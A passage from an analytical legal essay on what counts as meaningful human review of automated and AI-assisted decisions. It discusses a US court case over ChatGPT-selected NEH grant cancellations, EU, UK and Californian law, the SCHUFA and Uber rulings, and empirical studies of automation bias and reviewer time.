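The judge did not announce a general duty of human review. She also left the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act undecided, because recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that her court could hear such claims about grant money. She therefore did not rule on whether it is arbitrary to cancel a grant based on a 120-character answer from ChatGPT.

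If McDonald had written the prompt himself, read none of the applications and freely signed every letter, the ruling that DOGE lacked authority would not apply, although McMahon also thought the statute did not allow mass cancellations on ideological grounds. The rulings on speech and equal protection would still apply. The opinion would be little help to recipients if an agency used ChatGPT to find those who had not filed their financial reports and an authorized official approved the list without checking it. They could quote the words "meaningful review", but they would need some other law that requires such a review.

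McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from ending the grants again on the same or similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the money immediately. Her reasoning does not bind other judges. The government appealed on July 6, 2026, to the Second Circuit, the court that decided *KFC*. In late August 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing and reported no decision on the appeal.

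The scholarly associations have a separate appeal in the same court, filed in August 2025 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. That appeal concerns the closing of NEH offices and programs, not the ruling on the terminated grants. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) gave May 29, 2026, as the date for oral argument.

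### What an approval log would have shown

An ordinary approval log for these terminations would have looked fairly good. It would have listed the number of each grant, a date, and the name and title of the official legally in charge. An auditor who checked that name against a list of authorized approvers would have found no problem. The timing might have raised a question, since Fox reported on April 3 that 1,208 of the 1,220 terminations for organizations had gone out that night. But an agency can answer that its staff prepared the list over several weeks and the chairman approved it at the end.

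The termination letters said that the grant no longer served "the agency’s needs and priorities" and violated the terms of the grant agreement. One version mentioned the president's agenda but not DEI or ChatGPT. McMahon found that DOGE had not examined whether any recipient had broken the terms. A court with only the log and the letters would have known that McDonald's name was on the decision and that the stated reasons were generic, but not who had selected the grants.

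A more detailed log could have revealed some of the rest. A log that tied each action to a personal account would have shown that Fox sent the letters, although the agency might have called this clerical work. A record of opened files would have shown that Fox and Cavanaugh never looked at the applications. The use of ChatGPT became known because Fox's prompt and the answers survived in a spreadsheet. If he had typed the questions into a chat window and kept only a list of grants, the grantees might never have learned what he asked.

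McDonald emailed Fox to ask him to spare some of the grants, and the government kept the email. Even a detailed log of approvals would not have included this request, because McDonald did not make it in an approval system. If he had telephoned instead, the grantees would have had to rely on what the two men remembered and were willing to say.

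## European, British and Californian tests of meaningful human involvement

European data protection law attaches direct consequences to whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, whereas Judge McMahon's remark about "meaningful review" did not rest on a law that required it. The organization can follow the ordinary rules if someone was meaningfully involved; otherwise the law treats the decision as a **solely automated decision** and either forbids it or gives the affected person extra rights, such as an explanation and a chance to contest the result.

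A European company can avoid several duties by adding a person to the process, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much that person must do. American tax law creates the opposite incentive, because the IRS can avoid the approval requirement by automating a penalty.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces limits on solely automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that involved assessing someone's behavior solely on automated processing. A European directive extended these limits in 1995. Since 2018 they have been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

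Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

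The organization must also disclose that it makes automated decisions and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that the organization must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. To protect a trade secret, it must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

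If any human participation were enough, a company could avoid all of this by paying someone to press "OK". In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said the involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". Metikoš (2023), writing about Dutch rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, adds that the guidelines require the reviewer to have the power and the ability to change the decision. The guidelines also expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data.

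The authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the affected person never complains, and the CJEU later agreed. In November 2025 the European Commission tried to change this by proposing to reword the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Rijo's account of the law in October 2026 still gives the original wording. The proposal kept the word "solely", so even if it became law, people would still argue about what counts as human involvement.

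### A credit score that was itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the company. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

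This answer would have left her with nobody to ask, because the lender that made the decision generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA claimed to have made no decision. The CJEU saw this as a gap that would let companies get around Article 22. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was low.

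The CJEU treated the score as the decision and did not examine what any loan officer did. Because software had produced the score, the decision was solely automated, even if a loan officer studied the file afterward. The officer's work matters only as evidence of how much the lender relies on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the ruling therefore depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. A lender that often approves people with low scores after looking at their circumstances could argue that the score does not determine its decisions.

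Justice Kagan took nearly the opposite view in the telecommunications case, where she thought it did not matter how often the FCC revised a private company's figures. She asked whether the agency could reject them, while the CJEU asked what actually determined the outcome for the borrower. An outsider can apply the CJEU's approach more easily, because it requires statistics rather than testimony about what someone was thinking. However, an outsider using it cannot distinguish a bank that follows scores without checking them from one that checks each score and nearly always agrees.

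In Austria, the same issue arose over a system that the public employment service, the AMS, wanted to use. The system estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work and sorted people into three groups, which affected the support they would get. Advisers could change the grouping. In 2020 the data protection authority banned the system, partly because it feared that advisers would routinely accept its results. A federal court lifted the ban later that year because the advisers had the final say and the AMS had instructed them on how to use the results.

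Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back. It reasoned that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the advisers did, so the lower court had to examine how much the advisers relied on it in practice. That seems right, because instructions to think independently are only evidence of what the AMS wanted its advisers to do.

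### What a reviewer of airline passengers must check

The CJEU has been much more specific about reviewers in a counterterrorism case, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights group challenged a law implementing an EU directive on airline passengers. Airlines must send booking data to a national unit, whose software compares the data with police databases and with preset criteria for suspicious travel. A person must review each match individually before the unit passes it on to authorities such as the police.

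The court cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison were false matches. A reviewer who approves everything does great harm when so many matches are false.

The court allowed the system to continue but set strict conditions for the human review:

- The unit must give its reviewers clear, objective criteria. They have to check whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminated.
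- If the review does not produce a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on.
- Authorities that receive a match must give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the computer's.
- The unit must document the processing, including the human review, so that others can verify that it was lawful.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention or review. If nobody can tell why a system picked out a passenger, the reviewer cannot check the match.

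Employers and lenders do not have these duties, which come from a directive on passenger data and not from Article 22, but they could copy the approach. Reviewers told only to "review the recommendation" have to guess what might be wrong with it. Requiring them to answer two specific questions and record the answers tells them what to look for and lets an auditor later compare the answers with the file. Reviewers may still answer mechanically, especially if nearly every case gets the same answers.

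### Why Uber's reviewers did not count

Uber told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. The drivers lost their income from the app and asked Uber for information about the data and automated decisions behind the deactivations. Uber denied that the decisions were automated. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software flagged suspicious activity and that two employees on its risk team then handled each case under internal protocols.

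A lower court had accepted that description in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept it in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that Uber had not shown that the checks by its team in Krakow, Poland, were more than symbolic. Uber gave no examples or figures to support its account. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, from an EU agency that studies working conditions, describes this as a rejection of Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

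Uber's process looks better than most on paper, because two people handled each case and had written protocols. But protocols can be so strict that reviewers only confirm that the software raised a certain kind of flag. The most useful evidence would have been cases where the Krakow team cleared a driver the software had flagged. Uber was the party that could have produced them, and the GDPR makes companies responsible for demonstrating their compliance. McMahon drew a similar conclusion when the US government could not name any grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

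Because the court treated the deactivations as automated decisions, Uber had to explain them to the drivers. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by a drivers' union, reports that Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their general weighting. The court refused to let Uber withhold this information as a trade secret. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases and owed €584,000 in penalties. If the court had accepted the Krakow team's checks as meaningful, the drivers would have lost their GDPR right to learn how the decisions worked.

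In August 2026, after a complaint from French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for a more basic failure. CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, describes in *Automated decisions* (2026) a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber strongly disagrees with the decision, saying that its policies include human reviews and that it never automated permanent deactivations.

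A regulator can prove that nobody reviewed a case more easily than that somebody reviewed it badly. A fine of this size for having no reviewers gives other companies a strong reason to hire some, but much less reason to make sure those reviewers consider the cases.

### The British, Californian and Dutch definitions

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but on February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The parallel law enforcement rules, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), contain the same definition. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can decide by regulation whether particular kinds of cases meet the test.

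The Act also loosened the rules for decisions that fail the test. Organizations may now make most automated decisions about people, even significant ones, provided they inform the people affected, let them comment and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO, the British data protection regulator, as describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

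The ICO's draft guidance sets out what a reviewer must do and applies these criteria to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If a company reviews one decision in twenty, the other nineteen are automated, and the company must offer the safeguards for any that are significant. A bank that sets credit limits automatically and has a person look only at complaints is also making automated decisions. By contrast, the ICO accepts that a human made the decision when a personnel manager reviews attendance data from a clocking-in system and then chooses to warn an employee.

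The guidance also excludes some automation. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the software that rejects the others is only applying a human's rule. The same would be true of an AI agent that applies a manager's 90-day limit on refund claims. But an agent that refuses claims because they look suspicious is evaluating the customer, so its refusals would count as decisions.

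All this is provisional. The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until May 29, and on November 13 its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

California's privacy regulator finalized its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must comply with them from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A business is therefore exempt if its trained staff analyze the output and can change the decision.

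| Element | EU guidelines of 2017 | UK draft guidance of 2026 | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Competence | Ability to change the decision | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output |
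| Information | All relevant data | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but the review must come before the decision takes effect | No minimum |
| Independence | No separate requirement | Ability to influence the outcome | No separate requirement |
| Documentation | The organization's impact assessment should record the degree and stage of human involvement | A record of how the human was involved | None in the definition |

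The biggest gaps in these tests concern time and independence. A reviewer could meet every requirement on authority and training while having only ten seconds per case, or a boss who complains whenever the reviewer disagrees with the system. The ICO could still object to either arrangement, because it calls its list of criteria non-exhaustive. A Californian company that allowed ten seconds per case would have to argue that its reviewer had analyzed the output in that time.

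*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes a March 2025 draft on human intervention from the Dutch authority, under which reviewers need real authority to overrule the system and must use it when a case warrants it. The second requirement is valuable because a company cannot meet it just by writing that authority into a job description. But it is hard to enforce in a single case, because a regulator has to know that the system was wrong before it can blame the reviewer for agreeing.

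### Having the authority and using it

The EU, British and Californian tests all cover both the reviewer's position (authority and training) and the reviewer's conduct (considering the relevant data). On conduct, the British draft expects the reviewer to "assess and review" the decision, and the Californian rules expect analysis. A company can prove authority and training once, with a policy and a training certificate, and rely on that proof for thousands of decisions, but whether the reviewer considers the relevant data can differ from one case to the next.

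The main criticism is that companies can prove a reviewer had authority over a decision and simply assume that the reviewer considered it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, written for employers, says that human involvement must be active and genuine. But it then reduces this to ensuring that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it, a standard that a manager could meet without opening any applications.

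Some evidence suggests that this happens. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement, and the regulator's report on recruitment found that many employers are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Neither finding shows how many of these employers had a properly authorized reviewer who paid no attention and how many had no reviewer at all.

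The tests already require conduct, so a company that proves only the position has broken the law, as the Uber ruling shows. But the drivers had to go to an appeals court to establish this, and they already suspected that software had dismissed them. Someone who receives a rejection signed by a manager may have no reason to suspect software. If the company treats its decision as human, it also has no duty to explain the system's logic to that person or offer a human review, so people lose the rights that would help them discover that the review was a sham.

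The UK has good reason to treat doubtful cases as automated. If the ICO wrongly classifies a genuine human decision as automated, the company will usually have to explain the decision and offer another look at it, which is a modest burden. If the ICO wrongly classifies an automated decision as human, the affected person gets neither the explanation nor the second look. The argument is weaker in the EU, where classifying a decision as automated can make it unlawful. Companies everywhere might also stop paying for careful reviewers if regulators gave them no credit for it, so a company with good evidence from individual cases should be able to prove that its review was meaningful.

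The British approach also has the advantage that a company that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a person made it. Whether people are better off then depends on the human intervention they get when they complain, and the person who handles the complaint can also rubber-stamp the automated decision.

The courts may also require human judgment from British public bodies even where data protection law allows automation. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that officials to whom Parliament has given discretion must consider each case on its merits, and that they act unlawfully if they let someone else decide for them. Sales cites a 1992 case about a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. He thinks relying unthinkingly on an algorithm may be unlawful for the same reasons. Using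 one could be lawful if the official can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data.

Sales also suggests that courts should ask whether the official considered if the system's inputs were relevant to the decision, how accurate the system is in actual use, and how uncertain the link is between the inputs and the prediction. A fourth question is whether the official considered how much weight to give to facts that the system leaves out. A department could largely answer the first three questions once, for everyone, but not the fourth, because the missing facts differ from person to person.

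## The view that the system should be tested instead of the reviewer

An agency can answer three of Sales's four questions about an algorithm by testing it before any official reviews a case. According to the last of the four views, such tests protect people better than review by someone whose attention nobody can measure.

A good test result doesn't prove that anyone reviewed a particular case. If nobody looks at a benefits system's decisions, British law treats them as solely automated, even if the system is right 99% of the time. Supporters of testing therefore want to change what the law requires. They think human review is required mainly to prevent wrong decisions, and that it often does this badly.

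### Why Green distrusts the reviewer

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green objects to all three approaches because policymakers assumed that people could provide this oversight, while most of the research suggests that they can't.

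The main problem is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice although the evidence contradicts it. A caseworker makes a commission error by denying benefits to someone the software flagged for fraud and overlooking the pay slips that clear them. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations can make it worse, since people sometimes trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with an explanation. This is a problem for the British draft guidance, which expects reviewers to understand the system's logic.

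People also reject good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and some have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A high override rate (the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject) can therefore be a sign of bad review.

Green thinks the reviewer's task is badly designed. An agency buys software because the software predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. This argument is strongest when the reviewer and the software have the same information, and weaker when the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

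His second criticism is that human oversight makes bad systems look safe and shifts the blame for them. For example, police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. It seems unfair to put most of the blame on officers for trusting a tool their chief knew was that unreliable.

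Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions, with experiments showing that its staff can oversee the algorithm and that their decisions improve. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave the decision to people alone. He would therefore test reviewers as part of the system before it goes into use, instead of asking afterward whether one official considered one case.

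### Comparing AI with the officials it would replace

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) begins with the failings of human officials. People get tired, favor evidence that confirms what they already believe, and judge members of different races differently. The outcome of a Social Security disability claim can depend heavily on which official handles it. An agency should therefore ask whether an AI tool would do better than its current staff, not whether the tool is perfect.

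Coglianese and Lai apply the same comparison to the constitutional right to due process, which limits how the government may take away someone's liberty or property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court decides how much procedure the government must provide by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. An automated system that made fewer mistakes at a lower cost would probably pass this test easily. They even suggest that due process might one day require agencies to use algorithms, which would let a claimant challenge a decision because a human had made it.

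But they would automate a decision only if the agency can state its goal with mathematical precision and has data on many cases like the ones it will decide. No dataset could establish whether a particular defendant drove a red Corvette through a certain intersection on July 23. These conditions exclude many decisions that depend on disputed facts or on vague standards such as reasonableness.

Coglianese and Lai illustrate what AI could achieve with research suggesting that algorithms could reduce jailing before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. That figure is a projection, and a courtroom test of a different tool produced a much less encouraging result.

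### Whether the law already requires testing

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, argue that US law already implicitly requires agencies to test AI before relying on it for public benefits. Their due process argument starts from *Mathews*, under which a court has to weigh the risk that the government will wrongly deprive someone of benefits. If the agency has never measured how often its system is wrong, neither the agency nor the court can weigh that risk.

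Ho and colleagues' main example is Michigan, where automated software accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud and was wrong 93% of the time. According to them, a state court found that using the untested system violated Michigan's constitution. But a federal appeals court protected the agency's supervisors from liability, and based its ruling on the notices claimants had received and their chances to appeal. Ho and colleagues complain that judges who concentrate on one person's notice can miss a software fault that affects thousands.

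The second argument relies on arbitrary-and-capricious review. Under *State Farm*, an agency that adopts AI without examining its accuracy or the consequences of its errors has ignored an important aspect of the problem. Ho and colleagues admit that courts are reluctant to order agencies to conduct studies, and that the Supreme Court has barred judges from adding to the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking procedures. Courts are more willing to strike down a decision when the agency ignored an existing study. An agency might therefore be safer in court with no evidence than with unfavorable evidence.

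They also argue from federal purchasing rules, which encourage agencies to try new technology before buying it. But they concede that none of these laws explicitly requires evaluating AI, let alone comparing its performance with that of human staff. Their article is more persuasive as advice to courts and legislators than as a description of current law.

Ho and colleagues also worry that a duty to test only AI would favor human systems that nobody has ever measured. An agency can violate people's rights without any AI. In Missouri, an understaffed agency denied people food assistance for missing interviews that were practically impossible to schedule. A federal judge ordered it to report its call waiting times and how many applicants it denied for this reason. Ho and colleagues would therefore match the amount of testing to the stakes, allow small pilots to go ahead, and let an agency measure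 its staff and its new tool at the same time if it has no earlier figures.

For a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, they propose this cycle:

1. Measure the existing service, including what people ask and how often staff give them the right answer.
2. Choose a tool that addresses the worst problems. If most callers only want to know the status of a claim, a simple online portal may be better than a chatbot.
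3. Try the tool on a small, representative group and check a random sample of its answers, while continuing to measure the human service.
4. Compare the two, allowing for the possibility that people ask a chatbot different questions.
5. Keep checking after adoption, because the law, the software and people's questions all change.

The IRS has long tested its telephone help line in a similar way, and it now checks a random sample of recorded calls. Government auditors found in 1978 that about 87% of the help line's answers were correct. In 1989 the IRS tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask taxpayers. Accuracy seemed to improve by 21%, but the auditors objected that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. They were right to object, because the software could not have improved the answers if staff ignored it. The White House budget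 office refused to pay for more of the software until the IRS had tested it further.

### What happened when researchers tested people and software together

Ideally, researchers would compare people deciding alone, software deciding alone, and people deciding with the software's help. The law usually bars software from deciding important cases alone, so researchers have to estimate how it would have done.

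*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a randomized trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release arrested people on a promise to return to court or to require cash bail. A tool used their age and criminal history to predict whether they would miss court or commit a crime, and a formula turned the predictions into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose in which of about 1,900 cases the judge would receive the recommendation.

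Nobody can observe how a person who was given cash bail would have behaved without it, so the researchers could not calculate the judge's error rates. But because cases were randomly assigned to be decided with or without the tool, the two groups should have contained similar people. This let the researchers calculate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the tool.

The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see it, and in about 24% when the judge did. The tool therefore had some influence, but the judge's error rate did not change. The researchers estimated that the tool alone would have made worse decisions than the judge about people who might miss court or commit a violent crime, mostly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who didn't need it. A large language model deciding alone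 also did worse.

This result supports human judgment, since handing the decision to the tool would have made things worse. It also supports Green's demand for testing, because without a test the county would not have known that the recommendations did not improve the judge's accuracy. However, an earlier analysis of the same trial covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out in their own study, and other judges might respond differently. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

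The best evidence that people and software can work well together comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a 17-month trial in a Colorado county that involved 4,681 children and about 170 social workers. Teams of about five met each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The software gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county would place the child in foster care within two years. A computer randomly selected the families whose scores the teams could see.

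When teams could see the scores, the children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index that combined six kinds of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is about 11% of the gap in the index between children the county placed in foster care during the trial and the other children. The teams achieved this without investigating more families. The reduction in the index only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so other counties should repeat the experiment before relying on its exact size.

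The teams did not simply follow the scores. They investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, but chose better among them. Among children with the highest score whom the team decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above when it had. Social workers who knowingly departed from the score therefore seem to have had good reasons, although there were few such children.

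The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favored the software, it did no better than the teams that used it. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than it did with the teams deciding.

The social workers knew what the caller had just reported. This gave them a large advantage over the software, which relied mainly on the family's history and did not have the new allegation. Before the trial, the county had trained its staff with examples in which the score was misleading, such as a child with no history and a clear report of sexual abuse. The teams' notes suggest that seeing the score led them to talk more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family.

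The lesson from a chatbot trial is more mixed. Nava PBC, which built the chatbot, showed caseworkers AI-generated answers to hypothetical client questions in a randomized trial with 125 participants. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on difficult questions. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) summarizes the finding more cautiously, saying that such chatbots can help caseworkers when the chatbots are accurate. An average gain from mostly correct advice does not show that caseworkers notice incorrect advice, as a reviewer must. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which even dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

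These results suggest that automation bias depends a lot on the reviewer's situation. The dermatologists did worse because of a wrong answer, while the social workers had fresh information and colleagues to argue with. The trials differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the different results, but an organization can test its own reviewers, for instance by mixing known errors in with real cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, also treats human intervention as a source of risk that organizations need to manage.

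Green's general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms now looks too strong. He mentioned an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But he seems right that an agency should have to show that its own reviewers help, because the Allegheny staff's success is very little evidence that an official who has ten seconds and sees only a score would also catch errors.

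### Which objections evidence can settle

One objection to relying on tests is that a system can face circumstances it was not built for. A child protection score that works well on average can be far too low for a child whose family has no record. Coglianese and Lai accept that algorithms can fail when circumstances change, but reply that human judgment can too. This disagreement is about accuracy, so an agency can settle it with evidence by comparing how often reviewers correct the system in unusual cases with how often they wrongly change a correct result in ordinary ones. Collecting enough unusual cases may take years, though, and the agency may not recognize them in advance.

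Another objection is that tests measure average performance, while the government owes each person consideration of their own case. Suppose a system decides 98% of benefit claims correctly and staff decide only 90% correctly. A claimant whom the system wrongly rejects may still ask why nobody looked at her papers. If she means that a person would have noticed the mistake, she is making a claim about accuracy, which the agency can test. If she means that she deserved a hearing even if the result would have been the same, her objection is about fairness, and the agency can't answer it by citing error rates.

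In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that people should take part in the individual decisions AI makes about public benefits. They cite Green's article for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, but Green argues nearly the opposite there. They also acknowledge that there is little research on which kinds of oversight work for benefits. Their position would be stronger if it rested on fairness. Even Green accepts that decisions requiring ethical judgment or attention to someone's circumstances need human discretion.

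Ho and colleagues recognize that due process protects dignity as well as accuracy, and they suggest asking claimants how an AI tool treated them. A survey can measure whether claimants felt that the agency listened, but it can't determine whether they had a right to be heard by a person. The argument from fairness doesn't justify rubber-stamping either, because a reviewer who rubber-stamps a decision gives the claimant no consideration.

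The last objection is that someone must answer for the result. The wiretap case *Giordano* suggests that where the law requires an official's own judgment, even a perfect prediction of that judgment cannot replace it. Evidence about a system's accuracy does not settle who is responsible. Other evidence can show who chose the system, who knew about its faults and who could have stopped it, but people still have to decide which of them should answer for the result.

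Green would mainly blame the leaders who adopted the system. That would have been fairer in Detroit, and it fits Judge McMahon's refusal to let the government blame ChatGPT. But a director who approved a benefits system two years ago probably can't explain why it rejected a particular claimant last week. The claimant also needs someone who can look at her file, explain the decision and reverse it if it is wrong.

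## What review times, approval rates and planted errors can show

Software can record how long an official had a claimant's file open and how often they rejected what the AI system proposed. An organization can also plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the official catches. These measures cost much less than testimony, and they don't require asking officials what they were thinking. But people often draw conclusions that the measures don't support.

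### How long the reviewer took

Some of the most detailed data on review times concern judges who approve search warrants. An American police officer who wants a warrant writes a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it gives probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. These judges are much like someone who approves an AI agent's requests, because both receive requests that are ready to sign, many of which look alike.

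In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley studied 33,465 warrant applications that Utah police sent to 119 judges through an electronic system between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded to the second when the judge opened and decided each application. Half of the reviews took about three minutes or less, and one in ten took less than a minute. Excluding applications the police withdrew, judges approved about 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually.

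| Type of decision | Number | Median review time |
|---|---|---|
| All approvals | 29,809 | 2 min 50 s |
| Approvals in drunk-driving cases | 6,256 | 1 min 58 s |
| All other approvals | 23,553 | 3 min 11 s |
| Denials | 2,193 | 6 min 53 s |

Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. This may be partly because the software required judges to give a reason for a denial but let them approve a warrant that was already mostly filled in.

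Judges told De Figueiredo and colleagues that they don't need to read every word because many affidavits repeat standard text or nearly duplicate an earlier one. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the drunk-driving cases, then without near-duplicates, then without resubmitted applications, and the median review time hardly changed. They also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 0 means none and 1 is perfect), even when they counted only the words that described the facts. They concluded that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved.

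Utah's judiciary disputes the study. In a statement in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it says the study contains inaccurate data and puts the average review at about 12 minutes. Both figures could be right, because the researchers' three minutes is a median. The mean in their data was about nine minutes, even after they removed 17 extreme cases, because a few very long reviews pull it up. An organization that publishes only its mean review time can look careful even if most of its reviews are very quick.

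The longest approval in the Utah data took 84,698 minutes, or nearly 59 days, but the judge presumably did not spend all that time reading the affidavit. The clock ran from the moment the judge opened the file until the decision, whatever the judge did in between. A logged time is therefore the most time a reviewer can have spent on the file in that session. If reading the file would have taken longer, the log is strong evidence that the reviewer did not read it. A long time proves very little, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. For example, a company could lock the "approve" button for a minute, and every log would show at least a minute even if the reviewers spent it answering email.

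Whether a review was too short depends on what the reviewer had to read. One Utah judge took 46 seconds to approve a nighttime search in which officers could enter without knocking. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed justification, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute, while adults average 238. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant did not name the owner, so on its face it covered any phone that fit the description. Most cases are less clear, and de Figueiredo and colleagues admit that they have no standard for how long a review should take. A judge who has just read one application in a burglary case may need only seconds for the next if only the suspect's name differs.

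An auditor without detailed logs can still do a capacity check using only the number of approvals and the length of the working day. A reviewer who approves 1,000 AI outputs in eight hours has 28.8 seconds for each, without breaks. If each file has 500 words, reading one at average speed takes about two minutes, so the reviewer has time to read fewer than a quarter of them. The check also works when a reviewer opens ten files at once to make each review look longer.

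### The insurance claims that took 1.2 seconds

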